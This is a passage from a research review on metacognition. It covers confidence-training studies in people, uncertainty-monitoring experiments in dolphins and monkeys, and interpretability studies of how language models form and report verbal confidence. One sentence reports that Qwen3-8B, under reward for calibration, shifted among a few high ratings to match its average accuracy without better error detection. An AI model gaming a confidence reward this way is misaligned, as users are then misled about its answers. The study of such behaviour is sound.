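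The group trained on confidence scored better on the second test than on the first, while the control group scored worse. The gain was about the same in the memory task as in the brightness task. The data were ten times more likely under equal gains than under unequal ones.

But the score depends on the overall level of confidence (bias) as well as on how well confidence separates right choices from wrong ones, so Carpenter and colleagues also measured average confidence and metacognitive efficiency, the ratio meta-d′/d′. Both rose in the trained group. Going by their test statistics, group membership accounts for about 46% of the variation in how much average confidence changed, but only 11% for efficiency. The data were also inconclusive on whether the gain in efficiency carried over to the memory task, where efficiency was already high before training. The evidence for transfer is therefore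 good only for the score that includes bias.

### Better monitoring or a new use of the scale

Rouy, de Gardelle and colleagues (2022), in *Metacognitive Improvement*, identified two features of this design that could have produced the gain without any improvement in monitoring. First, the initial test offered no reward for good ratings, and earlier research had found that the prospect of a gain makes people state higher confidence. Second, the meaning of the scale changed. With two images to choose from, a pure guess is right half the time, so on the initial test "very low confidence" naturally meant about 50%. From the next session on, the formula treated it as 0%, or certainty of being wrong. Rouy and colleagues proposed a scale that runs from 50% to 100% instead. The average scores under each scale follow from the formula:

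| Rating | 0–100% scale, guessing | 0–100% scale, 75% sure | 50–100% scale, guessing | 50–100% scale, 75% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Under the original scale, people who were guessing earned less if they rated their confidence 1 than if they rated it 2 or 3. Someone who was right 75% of the time would gain 0.17 per choice by switching from always rating 2 to always rating 3, without getting better at telling which choices were wrong. Qwen3-8B did something similar under RLCR when it shifted among a few high confidence values until its average confidence roughly matched its accuracy.

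The timing of the change also suggests that participants began using the scale differently. When Rouy and colleagues reanalyzed the original data, confidence jumped between the last five choices of the initial test and the first five of the first training session. The first block of feedback came only after 27 choices, so the new instructions and a few practice trials must have been enough to cause the jump. Efficiency also rose between those two sessions. From the first training session to the final test, the trained group's efficiency did not improve significantly more than the control group's. Carpenter and colleagues had described a gradual rise over the eight sessions, and one of the reanalyses, which used all eight, slightly favored a difference between the groups.

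Rouy and colleagues then ran a preregistered replication that rewarded every session and used the 50–100% scale throughout. They planned to recruit until the data favored one hypothesis over the other by a factor of five. They reached that threshold at their first check, with 18 people. The data were about six times more likely if training had no effect on efficiency than if it had one. The sample was small, and the comparison group was the original control group, which had received no reward on the initial test. The new participants also started with somewhat higher efficiency, which may have left them less room to improve.

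The two teams also disagree about whether a shift in confidence could raise efficiency by itself. In simulations by Carpenter and colleagues, such a shift should lower efficiency. Rouy and colleagues reply that real people may apply two confidence levels more consistently than four, so someone who stops using the lower half of the scale could appear more discerning. Rahnev (2025) tested 17 measures of metacognition and found that bias affects them only weakly, which gives some support to Carpenter and colleagues. But most of the measures also had poor test-retest reliability, so any before-and-after comparison in a few dozen people is fragile. Rewarding confidence clearly changed how people used the scale, but neither experiment establishes that it made them better at detecting their own errors.

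Other experiments have tested whether such training changes what people do. Engeler and Gilbert (2020), in *The effect of metacognitive training on confidence and strategic reminder setting*, had people predict how well they would remember, gave them feedback on those predictions, and tested whether this affected their decisions about when to set reminders. *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* (2026) describes the evidence for such an effect from this and other earlier work as limited. In its own two experiments, predictions with feedback improved both calibration and the use of reminders. However, people can use reminders better without knowing which items they will forget. Those who underrate their memory in general may set too many reminders, and correcting that general impression would be enough to fix this.

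### The uncertain response and the associative objection

Animals can't state a percentage, so experimenters offer them a way to avoid difficult trials and record when they use it. J. D. Smith and colleagues published the first study of this kind in 1995. They trained a dolphin to press one paddle for a tone of 2,100 Hz and another for any lower tone, then added a third paddle that replaced the current trial with an easy one. The dolphin rarely pressed the third paddle after very low tones and pressed it more often as the tones approached 2,100 Hz, where it made more mistakes.

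The dolphin may have been monitoring its own uncertainty, but according to the associative objection, it could also have learned which tones are rewarded less often. Suppose the dolphin is right half the time at 2,090 Hz. Choosing either of the first two paddles then earns a reward on half the trials, while the third paddle leads to an almost certain reward a moment later. An animal using only a lookup table of each paddle's average reward, organized by pitch instead of topic, will press the third paddle whatever its own state on that trial.

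Researchers usually looked for two signs of metacognition in these tasks. The animal should decline more of the difficult trials, and it should be more accurate on trials it chooses to take than on those it is forced to take. Jozefowiez and colleagues (2009) built a simple model from familiar learning principles, without any monitoring, and it produced both signs in most of the tasks. The same signs in a language model would therefore be weak evidence of monitoring.

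Smith's group responded by giving feedback only at the end of each block of trials, and in a rearranged order, so that animals could not tell which choice had earned which reward (Couchman, Coutinho and colleagues, 2010, *Beyond stimulus cues and reinforcement signals*). Monkeys still declined the hardest trials, as humans did. Le Pelley (2012), in *Metacognitive Monkeys or Associative Animals?*, argued that simple reinforcement learning could still explain the monkeys' behavior.

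Learned payoffs are only one of the alternatives. *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans* (Hampton, 2009) distinguishes private mechanisms, which use an animal's privileged access to its own mental states, from public ones, which use information that an observer could also have. An animal could use its own behavior as well as cues in the stimulus. Animals often hesitate when they don't know the answer, and they could learn that hesitation predicts failure. The responses may also compete with each other. If the dolphin feels no strong urge to press either of the first two paddles after a difficult tone, it is more likely to press the third by default.

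Another experiment by Smith and colleagues (1998) shows how hard it is to exclude all of these at once. Monkeys saw four shapes in a row and then had to judge whether a test shape was one of them. They remembered the middle shapes worst and declined tests on those more often. Nothing visible in the test showed a shape's position in the list, so cues in the stimulus can't explain the pattern. But one monkey, Baker, also often declined when the shape had not been in the list at all, although he was very accurate on those trials. Hampton suggests checking whether Baker was slow to respond on them. If he was, he may have declined because he was hesitating, even where hesitation didn't predict errors.

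### Declining before the test and betting after it

In an experiment published in 2001, Hampton had monkeys decide whether to take a memory test before they saw it. A monkey studied an image and waited. It could then accept the test, which earned a favorite food if it picked the right image, or decline and receive a less attractive food for certain. On some trials it had to take the test. The monkeys were more accurate on the tests they accepted than on those they had to take. Because they chose before seeing the answer options, they could not have been reacting to their own hesitation over those options, and accepting the test did not compete with picking an image.

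Hampton also changed the task in ways that affected memory directly. On some trials no image appeared at the start, and the monkeys overwhelmingly declined the test that followed. They also declined more often after longer delays. But an observer could also have noticed a missing image or a long delay, like a missing paragraph in the HotpotQA questions. The difference between accepted and forced tests is stronger evidence of introspection because it also appeared in the ordinary trials. The one remaining public explanation is that a monkey recognizes from its posture or general arousal whether it is attentive. This could explain the trials with no image only if seeing an image triggers the attentive state. Hampton tentatively concludes, by elimination, that introspection is the most likely explanation.

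Kornell, Son and Terrace (2006), in *Transfer of Metacognitive Skills and Hint Seeking in Monkeys*, a working paper whose experiments appeared in a journal the next year, placed the confidence judgement after the answer. Monkeys answered and then made a bet before learning whether they were right. Ferrigno et al. (2019) give the stakes used in this kind of task. A large bet wins three tokens after a right answer and loses three after a wrong one, a small bet always wins one, and the monkey receives food once it has enough tokens. If P is the chance of being right, the large bet is at least as good on average when

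3P − 3(1 − P) ≥ 1, which is the same as P ≥ 2/3.

Kornell and colleagues trained monkeys to bet on their answers in perceptual tasks, then gave them a memory task with different stimuli. The monkeys still made more large bets after right answers than after wrong ones. Memorized payoffs for particular images can't explain this transfer. But slow responses went with both wrong answers and small bets, and slowness probably predicts errors in both kinds of task. The monkeys could have learned to bet small after a slow answer and then applied the same rule to the memory task.

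In a second experiment, monkeys learned to ask for hints on problems they would otherwise have had to solve by trial and error. This form of control resembles a language model asking for help. But the monkeys learned to use hints as a new skill, so the result doesn't show that training in betting had made them seek help.

Hampton's assessment of which public explanations could account for each experiment is as follows:

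| Experiment | Cues in the stimulus | The animal's own behavior | Competing responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin avoids difficult tones | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Monkeys decline tests on a list of shapes | Ruled out | Possible | Possible |
| Monkeys bet after answering | Ruled out | Possible | Ruled out |
| Monkeys decline a test before seeing it | Ruled out | Unlikely | Ruled out |

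### What critics still dispute

Later brain experiments weaken the explanation that monkeys judge their confidence by how slowly they respond. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, a 2024 review, describes studies in which disrupting part of the prefrontal cortex made monkeys' confidence judgements worse but left their accuracy on the task unchanged. In one, by Cai and colleagues, monkeys used their reaction time as a cue only when that area was disrupted. According to the review, researchers largely agree that simple association cannot explain every result, though no single type of experiment rules out every other explanation. Hampton (2019) also concludes that some of the monkeys' behavior appears to rest on introspection.

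Researchers have also tried to avoid training by hiding food in opaque tubes that a monkey can look into before choosing. In *Spontaneous Metacognition in Rhesus Monkeys*, 120 monkeys each chose only once, so they couldn't learn from rewards during the experiment. They tended to go straight to the right place if they had seen a person hide the food, and to look inside first if something had blocked their view. They could still have been following a familiar routine of searching whenever they didn't know where food was. *Peek a boo! Information seeking about food and functionality in capuchin monkeys* (2025) tried to test this possibility by offering several ways to search. In *Metacognition in wild Japanese macaques* (2024), some animals looked less when looking took more effort and others looked more when the food was better, but only one did both.

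The dispute is partly about what should count as monitoring. Hampton considers an animal's own hesitation public information, because an observer with a stopwatch could use it to make the same prediction. Under the functional definition of self-monitoring, hesitation can count as part of the animal's own state. Relying on the payoff table for tones does not count as monitoring under either definition.

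### Criteria for testing a trained model

The first criterion for a language model is that it should earn no reward on the test items. Developers can easily ensure this by keeping the model's weights fixed during the test. But a model can bring habits formed by earlier rewards, so it also matters whether training rewarded the same action on similar questions. Using a new task helps only if the old cues no longer work. For the monkeys, slowness may have been a cue that predicted errors in both tasks.

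To control for cues in the stimulus, experimenters can compare questions that look equally difficult to an outsider but differ in whether the model being tested knows the answer. The timing of the option to abstain also matters. If "I don't know" is one of several possible responses, the model may choose it only because no answer has a high probability, as may have happened with the dolphin's third paddle. Offering the choice to abstain before showing the answer options would avoid some of this competition between responses.

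Finally, a study has to separate sensitivity from bias, and the dispute over Carpenter and colleagues' training shows that this depends on a fair baseline. The confidence scale should have the same meaning and the same incentives before and after training. In the main RLCR experiment, the comparison model had never received a reward for stating its confidence. It may have had a usable signal in its answer probabilities but no incentive to report it, like people on an unrewarded first test.

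## How a model produces a confidence statement

Models state a confidence even when nobody has rewarded them for it. To judge what a reward adds, we need to know where that statement comes from. Researchers have considered rival accounts of when the model computes its confidence and from what.

A model might compute its confidence only when prompted for it, using the question and its answer (the just-in-time account). Alternatively, it might assess the answer as it finishes writing it and store the result in its activations for later use (the cached account).

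Accounts of where a model's confidence comes from can be first-order or second-order, terms borrowed from the neuroscience of decisions. In a first-order account, the signal that selected the answer also supplies the confidence, so stated confidence would be a readout of answer probability. In a second-order account, the model evaluates the finished answer separately, using partly different information. This separate evaluation can disagree with the choice, which allows the model to catch mistakes. If a model instead always picks the most probable answer and uses that same probability as its confidence, it has no basis for rejecting the answer afterwards, because no alternative scored higher.

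The design of language models makes it possible to test when a model computes its confidence. A model processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or marks such as line breaks. The activations at each token can depend only on that token and the ones before it. So if the request for a confidence rating comes after the answer, the activations at the answer cannot depend on the request.

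### Changing the signal inside Gemma 3

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, studied Gemma 3 27B. They showed the model a trivia question with the answer it had given earlier, then asked it to rate its confidence in that answer, without reasoning first, by choosing one of ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The model had answered 77% of the questions correctly. Its ratings had a calibration error of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71, so they carried some information about which answers were correct.

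The experiments compare three positions in the prompt: the colon just before the answer, where the network computes the answer's first token; the line break just after the answer; and the final colon, where it computes the rating. The token after the line break served as a control.

Kumaran and colleagues first steered the model's activations with a vector, the average difference in activations between correctly answered questions that the model had rated "Almost certain" and those it had rated "No chance". Adding this vector at the line break raised the model's ratings and subtracting it lowered them, most strongly in layers 21 to 25 of the network's 62. At the final colon, steering worked best in layers 30 to 35. It had no effect at the control token or at the colon before the answer. A signal that can change the rating is therefore present right after the answer, before the request for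 a rating, and acts at the final colon only in later layers.

Steering shows that an artificial signal can change the rating, but the model might not normally use such a signal. To test this, the researchers replaced the answer's tokens with an average over other answers, so that the model could no longer judge its answer. Ratings that had been high fell to the lowest class. The researchers then restored the original activation at a single token and layer, a method called activation patching. At layer 25, restoring the line break recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring the control token recovered none. Restoring the final colon recovered nearly all of it, but only in late layers, where the network is about to turn that activation into the rating anyway.

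They also tried the reverse, called ablation, in which they left the answer intact and overwrote one activation with an average over high- and low-confidence questions. This partly disrupted the confidence ratings at the line break, where the effect peaked at layer 25, and at the final colon after layer 30.

These results could also occur if the line break held only a copy of the answer and later layers worked out a rating from it. Kumaran and colleagues therefore took the activation at the line break from one question and inserted it into another, leaving the text of the second question and its answer unchanged. If the inserted activation contained only an answer, such as the name of a river, and the new question was about a film director, the mismatch might disrupt the rating, but the disruption shouldn't depend on how confident the model had been about the river.

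Swapping in line-break activations from low-confidence questions lowered the ratings of high-confidence questions, and swapping in the opposite direction raised the ratings of low-confidence ones. Both shifts were larger than the changes caused by swaps between questions with similar confidence, and they were largest at layer 26. The activations at the line break therefore carry information about confidence that still affects the rating when moved to a different question.

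But the swap can't rule out every kind of content. An activation from a low-confidence question may carry the information that the subject is obscure, and a model that rates obscure subjects lower would react the same way. It would then be using knowledge about a type of question, as with the lookup table for capitals and prizes, rather than reading its own state.

### How the signal reaches the rating

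Attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. Kumaran and colleagues blocked it between chosen tokens in a short prompt that asked for confidence as a digit from 0 to 9. Blocking the final colon's access to the question and answer changed about 10% of the ratings, the same as blocking its access to the control token. Blocking the colon's access to the line break changed about 21%, with the largest effect in layers 30 to 36. Blocking the line break's access to the answer changed about 20%, with the largest effect in layers 22 to 28. Information about confidence therefore seems to travel from the answer to the line break, then to the final colon.

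Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't compute its confidence from scratch at the final colon. It could still compute part of it at other tokens after the request. In the original prompt with ten phrases, more than a hundred tokens separate the line break from the final colon, and those tokens can draw on the answer too. When the researchers blocked all later tokens from accessing the answer, 70% of the ratings changed. When they let only the line break access it, 40% still changed. Storage at the line break preserved many of the ratings but not all, and the researchers call it the dominant pathway rather than the only one.

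For the same reason, the 24.3% recovery is consistent with either a strong stored signal competing with damaged copies or a weak one among several others. The researchers restored one token in one layer while the damaged answer continued to affect the rest of the network. The recovery therefore doesn't mean that the stored signal supplies about a quarter of the rating.

A follow-up experiment found such copies. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 3 27B whether its own answers were right, and damaged the answer in the same way. Restoring the line break then recovered about 74% of the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and restoring the answer's last token recovered all of it. Overwriting the line break alone had no effect. Overwriting both tokens did more damage around layer 27 than overwriting the last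 token alone, which suggests that they hold overlapping information. The line break is the easier place to study an evaluation of the answer because the last token is also part of the answer, although the model can judge its answers without the line break.

The main results also held for a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B, and for Gemma both on mathematics problems and with ratings from 0 to 100. In Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that reasons in writing before it answers, restoring and swapping activations at the line break still changed the rating. Overwriting the line break did not, probably because information about confidence had built up throughout the written reasoning.

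Two features of the setup limit what "automatic" can mean here. The model was reading one of its earlier answers rather than writing a new one, and the prompt's opening line told it so. That line didn't mention confidence, but it may have prompted some evaluation. Kumaran and colleagues also kept the wording of each prompt fixed, so they did not test whether telling the model to respond "uncertainly" would change the stored signal or only the phrase it output.

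### A separate evaluation of the answer

The evidence on the source of stated confidence favors a second-order account. Kumaran and colleagues computed six summaries of the probabilities that Gemma had given to the tokens of its answer, such as their average and minimum. Together these explained only 10% of the variation in stated confidence, and activations at the line break explained a further 38%. Steering, restoring and overwriting the colon before the answer did not change the rating. Because that colon determines only the answer's first token, these interventions don't test the rest of a longer answer, but the six summaries cover all of its tokens.

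The yes-or-no experiment supports the same conclusion. Among Gemma's wrong answers, stated confidence predicted which ones the model would reject with an AUROC of 0.74, while answer probability did no better than chance, at 0.48. Kumaran and colleagues also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that separates two groups along one direction in the activations. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.89 using activations at the line break, which the network computes before it receives the request to check the answer.

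But a separate evaluation can still be poor. Gemma classified 68% of its wrong answers as right. In the earlier experiment, the average probability of the answer's tokens separated right from wrong answers slightly better than stated confidence did (AUROC 0.75 versus 0.71).

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, found a similar split between confidence and accuracy when they studied small open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. In Qwen2.5-7B, one direction in the activations predicted how often the model would answer a question correctly over 50 attempts, even when the prompt didn't mention confidence. Another direction predicted the model's stated confidence. The cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, stayed below 0.04.

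Miao and Ungar could also steer the confidence that models stated. On TriviaQA, Llama's average stated confidence was 48%, and steering moved it as low as 18% and as high as 88%. But they built the steering vectors by comparing prompts that told the model to be more or less confident, so the vectors may represent a confident way of talking as well as an assessment of the answer.

### What stated confidence predicts

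A confidence rating might be useful to the model without being an accurate guide for the user. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested this by comparing how well the same rating predicts whether an answer is right with how well it predicts whether the model will later keep that answer.

Each model first answered a question and, in a separate request, rated its confidence. Neither prompt mentioned abstention. The model then saw its answer again and chose whether to show it to a fictitious user or abstain. This last prompt included a warning that some questions had no correct option and that it was better to be safe than sorry.

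Four of the models (Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B) took two multiple-choice tests without written reasoning. The tests were a four-option version of SimpleQA and the ten-option science and engineering questions of MMLU-Pro. Kumaran compared each model's stated confidence with the probability it gave to its chosen option. The table shows the AUROC of each measure for both outcomes.

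| Model and test | Stated confidence, correctness | Stated confidence, abstention | Answer probability, correctness | Answer probability, abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, SimpleQA | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 4, SimpleQA | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Qwen 3, SimpleQA | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 3, MMLU-Pro | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
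| Gemma 4, MMLU-Pro | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o, MMLU-Pro | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Qwen 3, MMLU-Pro | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.67 |

In every row, stated confidence predicted abstention better than it predicted correctness, and answer probability predicted correctness better than stated confidence did. On average, answer probability predicted abstention and correctness about equally well. Removing the warning from the prompt cut GPT-4o's abstention on SimpleQA from 72% to 35% but did not change the overall pattern.

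These ratings were phrases, and percentages gave similar results overall, but the format mattered a lot for some models. On SimpleQA, Qwen's percentages predicted its abstention with an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.65 for its phrases. On MMLU-Pro, Gemma 4 wrote "100" for almost every answer, which made its percentages useless. A weak result on one rating scale therefore doesn't show that a model lacks the underlying signal.

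Kumaran also ran the same two tests on four models that reason in writing: Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 Think, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen 3 235B with its reasoning turned on. These models also answered two sets of expert-level questions, SuperGPQA-hard and Humanity's Last Exam. Stated confidence predicted abstention better than it predicted correctness in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and test, with a median difference of 0.16. On Humanity's Last Exam, Qwen got 9% of the questions right but abstained on only 25%.

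Answer probability is a less useful comparison for these models because a model may have reached its answer long before writing it. In four of the seven combinations where Kumaran could measure answer probability, stated confidence predicted correctness better.

### A readiness to commit, or a poor estimate

The difference between the two AUROCs doesn't by itself show that stated confidence is about something other than correctness. Any graded estimate used to make a yes-or-no decision will predict the decision better than it predicts the truth. The imaginary model states 90% on half of its questions and 30% on the other half, and is right exactly that often. If it abstains whenever it states 30%, its confidence predicts abstention perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but predicts correctness with an AUROC of only 0.81. The difference of 0.19 is larger than the median for the reasoning models,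 even though this model's confidence is perfectly calibrated.

Kumaran tried to test whether stated confidence is just a noisy estimate of correctness by statistically removing the part of it that answer probability could explain. If it is, Kumaran argued, the remainder should be noise that predicts neither correctness nor abstention. For the four models without written reasoning, the remainder still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). Kumaran concluded that stated confidence contains a separate component related to commitment. When Kumaran instead removed from answer probability the part that stated confidence could explain, the remainder predicted both correctness (0.69) and abstention (0.63).

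This argument works only if the noise affects the rating but not the decision. Suppose the model uses the same imperfect estimate of whether it is right both to rate its confidence and to decide whether to commit. Errors in that estimate will then affect both, so they will predict abstention without predicting correctness, which is what Kumaran found. The analysis does show that the remainder isn't evidence about the truth that answer probability missed, but it doesn't show whether the remainder reflects a readiness to commit or a faulty estimate of being right.

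Kumaran then looked for the decision whether to abstain in the models' activations. In Gemma 4, a linear probe on the token right after the answer predicted whether the model would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, before the model had seen the request to decide. Stated confidence and answer probability together predicted abstention with an AUROC of only about 0.82. A probe for correctness at the same token reached 0.66. At the end of the question, before the options and the answer, the probes reached 0.68 for abstention and 0.53 for correctness. An obscure topic can therefore explain part of the abstention signal, but much of it arises only after the model has seen the options and its answer. Gemma 3 gave similar results.

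The directions that the two probes found were almost at right angles, with a cosine of −0.01 in Gemma 4 and −0.025 in Gemma 3. This is weaker evidence of two separate systems than it may seem, because two random directions in Gemma 3's 5,376-dimensional activation space usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero. The correctness probe was also not very accurate, so its direction is uncertain. When Kumaran computed directions for stated confidence and answer probability from the average difference between high- and low-scoring questions, the two overlapped considerably, with a cosine between 0.35 and 0.48 in the relevant layers of Gemma 4 and about 0.80 in Gemma 3. Miao and Ungar's angles also depended on the method. Comparing group averages gave cosines as high as 0.26 when Qwen only rated its confidence, and as low as −0.63 when it also had to solve the problem.

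Steering gives better evidence that the signal affects behavior. Kumaran and colleagues had already changed how often Gemma 3 abstained by steering it with a vector based on answer probability. For Gemma 4, Kumaran built a vector from stated confidence and removed its overlap with answer probability. Steering towards low confidence made the model abstain more often. Steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because Gemma 4 abstained on only about 15% of questions without steering. Steering with the part of answer probability that doesn't overlap with stated confidence also changed how often the model abstained, so the decision seems to depend on both signals. The model writes its rating and decides whether to abstain in separate requests. Kumaran claims that both depend on a shared internal state, not that the rating causes the decision.

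Kumaran interprets that state as a readiness to commit, and stated confidence as a partial report of it. If so, the model would not be hedging just for show, because its stated confidence depends on an internal state that also guides its behavior. But it would mislead a user who takes "highly likely" to describe the answer's chance of being right.

The state could also be a poor estimate of correctness that the model still relies on. Koriat and Goldsmith's students behaved this way on the deceptive questions, where their confidence was a much better predictor of whether they would answer than of whether they were right. Kumaran allows that an inaccurate estimate still counts as confidence. An experimenter could help distinguish the two interpretations by announcing a heavy penalty for wrong answers before asking for the rating. The penalty should lower a readiness to commit but not an estimate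 of being right.

The interpretations also imply different effects of training. If one faulty estimate determines both the rating and the decision, a reward that corrects the estimate should also improve the model's decisions. If the rating reflects a readiness to commit, a reward for accuracy might instead teach the model to base its rating on answer probability, without changing its decisions. In models without written reasoning, answer probability already tracks correctness better than the rating does.

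## What stated confidence tracks after training

Training can improve a model's stated confidence by teaching it how confident to be on each topic, or by teaching it to detect how strongly it favors one answer over the others. To tell which the model has learned, researchers compare its stated confidence after training with a measure other than accuracy.

### Early training on "I know"

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained models at the AI company Anthropic to predict, from a question alone, the probability that they could answer it, called P(IK) for "I know". For each trivia question, they drew 30 answers from the model and used the share that were correct as the training target. They had hoped to have the model write the probability as a percentage, but early experiments showed no major gains. Instead, they added a small extra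 output that turns the activations at the end of the question into a probability.

The table gives the AUROC of these predictions for their largest model, which had 52 billion parameters.

| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on trivia, arithmetic, stories and code |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Story completion | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
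| Maths word problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

Training on trivia helped with other tasks, but calibration transferred worse than discrimination. On story completion, the model trained on trivia gave low probabilities to nearly everything.

The predictions also changed with the text around a question. The model predicted an 18% chance that it would correctly name the state whose rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, but 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before the question. A model relying on a fixed list of difficult topics would not have changed its prediction. But anyone who saw the article would also expect a right answer. Kadavath and colleagues warned that their models might be learning how hard a question is in general.

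### Accuracy nearby, consistency further away

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, used a similar design to find out what the trained prediction tracks. They trained ten open models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Phi families, most with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Each model learned to predict its own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them, without any written reasoning.

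With fixed options, two quantities follow exactly from the probabilities that the model gives to each option. Its accuracy on a question is the probability of the correct option. Its output consistency is

consistency = 1 − H / log M

where M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are. Consistency is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when a single option has all the probability. For a question with four options, the formulas give these values:

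| Probabilities | Consistency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 97% on the correct option, 1% on each other | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| 70% on the correct option, 10% on each other | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| 25% on every option | 0 | 0.25 |
| 70% on one wrong option, 10% on each other | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| 97% on one wrong option, 1% on each other | 0.88 | 0.01 |

Stated confidence that tracks accuracy falls steadily from the top of the table to the bottom, but confidence that tracks consistency falls to the middle row and then rises again, because it is as high for consistently wrong answers as for consistently right ones.

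The questions came in five variants: the science and general-knowledge set MMLU-Pro with four or ten options, the medical set MedMCQA with four, and a new arithmetic set with four or ten. Yax and colleagues assigned whole topics to either training or testing, so philosophy and ophthalmology, for example, appeared only in the tests. The arithmetic test was multiplication by one-digit numbers. The models had trained on addition and subtraction with one-digit numbers and on multiplication by larger ones, so this test was much closer to its training data than the others.

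The researchers added adapters, which are small sets of trainable weights, and a linear probe that turns the network's final activations into a number between 0 and 1. They trained both to reduce the squared difference between that number and the model's accuracy. The adapters leave the network unable to answer questions, so a modified copy of each model predicts how accurately the original will answer.

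Before training, the confidence percentages the models wrote had almost no relation to their accuracy on the test topics. The average correlation was 0.04, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means a perfect one. After training, the average was 0.73, and the correlation had risen for every model on every dataset.

On the medical test, Qwen3.5-9B's trained prediction correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The prediction was high for many questions on which the model consistently chose a wrong option. It never fell below 25%, the accuracy of random guessing, although the model's actual accuracy was often far lower. On the arithmetic test, the prediction correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

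To compare all the models, Yax and colleagues subtracted one correlation from the other:

Δr = r(prediction, accuracy) − r(prediction, consistency)

A positive Δr means that the prediction follows accuracy more closely than consistency, and a negative Δr means the reverse. Every trained model was also tested on all five datasets.

| Training questions | Test questions | Average Δr |
|---|---|---|
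| Arithmetic | Arithmetic, either number of options | +0.23 |
| Arithmetic | Science and medicine | −0.14 |
| Science or medicine | New topics in the same dataset | −0.12 |
| Science or medicine | All five datasets | −0.13 |

The stated confidence of models trained on science or medicine tracked consistency even on arithmetic. The positive values appeared only when the model had trained on very similar problems, so arithmetic itself doesn't explain them.

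A prediction can still be useful when Δr is negative. When a competent model consistently chooses one option, it is usually right, so consistency and accuracy mostly agree. A prediction based entirely on consistency would correlate better with consistency than with accuracy, even if it were the best estimate available to the model. But even though the models were trained to predict accuracy, their predictions on unfamiliar topics track consistency more closely.

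Yax and colleagues then looked at individual questions. They measured how far each test question lay in meaning from the 100 nearest training questions, using a separate model that turns text into vectors. They compared this distance with

Δe = |accuracy − prediction| − |consistency − prediction|

which is positive when the prediction is closer to consistency than to accuracy. The correlation between distance and Δe was 0.49, so distance accounts for about a quarter of the variation. That figure pools arithmetic with science and medicine, which differ in other ways too. It supports the idea that distance matters without showing that distance alone decides which signal the prediction follows.

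The model's predictions also came to track consistency and accuracy at different times. On science and medicine, the correlation between predictions and consistency peaked early in training and then stayed level. With further training, predictions on the training questions came to match accuracy almost perfectly, while predictions on new topics continued to follow consistency. The later learning was therefore close to memorizing how well the model does on particular questions. On arithmetic, predictions began to follow accuracy more closely than consistency almost immediately.

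Consistency tracking doesn't depend on reading the network's final layers, but accuracy tracking seems to. The probe originally sat at the end of the network, where activations are about to become answer probabilities, so it may have picked up consistency by accident. When Yax and colleagues repeated the training with the probe halfway through the network, predictions became less accurate overall (r = 0.55) but followed consistency on science and medicine as closely as before (Δr = −0.13). The advantage for accuracy on arithmetic nearly vanished (Δr fell to 0.02), and so did the effect of distance.

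### First-person and third-person self-knowledge

Yax and colleagues describe consistency tracking as first-person metacognition because the model reads its own state, specifically how concentrated its beliefs about the options are. Every question produces such a state, which would explain why this ability carries over to new subjects. They describe accuracy tracking as third-person metacognition because the model has learned from examples how well it does on familiar kinds of question. An outside observer could learn the same thing, and a lookup table of topics could hold it. They point out that this knowledge may not carry over to new subjects, just as knowing someone's taste in films needn't tell you anything about their taste in food.

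If this interpretation is right, training teaches a model to monitor something about itself, namely how settled its answer is, and that is the ability that generalizes. A settled answer can still be false, so the model would give high confidence to an error it makes every time, like the students who answered Sydney.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines an error as self-consistent if 15 further samples all agree with the model's wrong answer. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) tested two models without confidence training on 100 trivia questions. Three extra samples all supported the wrong answer in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight. Stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than agreement among samples did, with AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.94 against 0.77 and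 0.79, although seventeen errors are too few for a firm comparison.

Confident errors may be especially common where a model has learned something incompletely. *The Source of Competence Shapes Metacognition in Language Models* reports that partial or outdated memory makes models much more overconfident than complete ignorance does. For example, a model that has learned only last year's winner of a prize may give that name every time it is asked for the current winner, whereas a model with no information about the prize may vary its answer.

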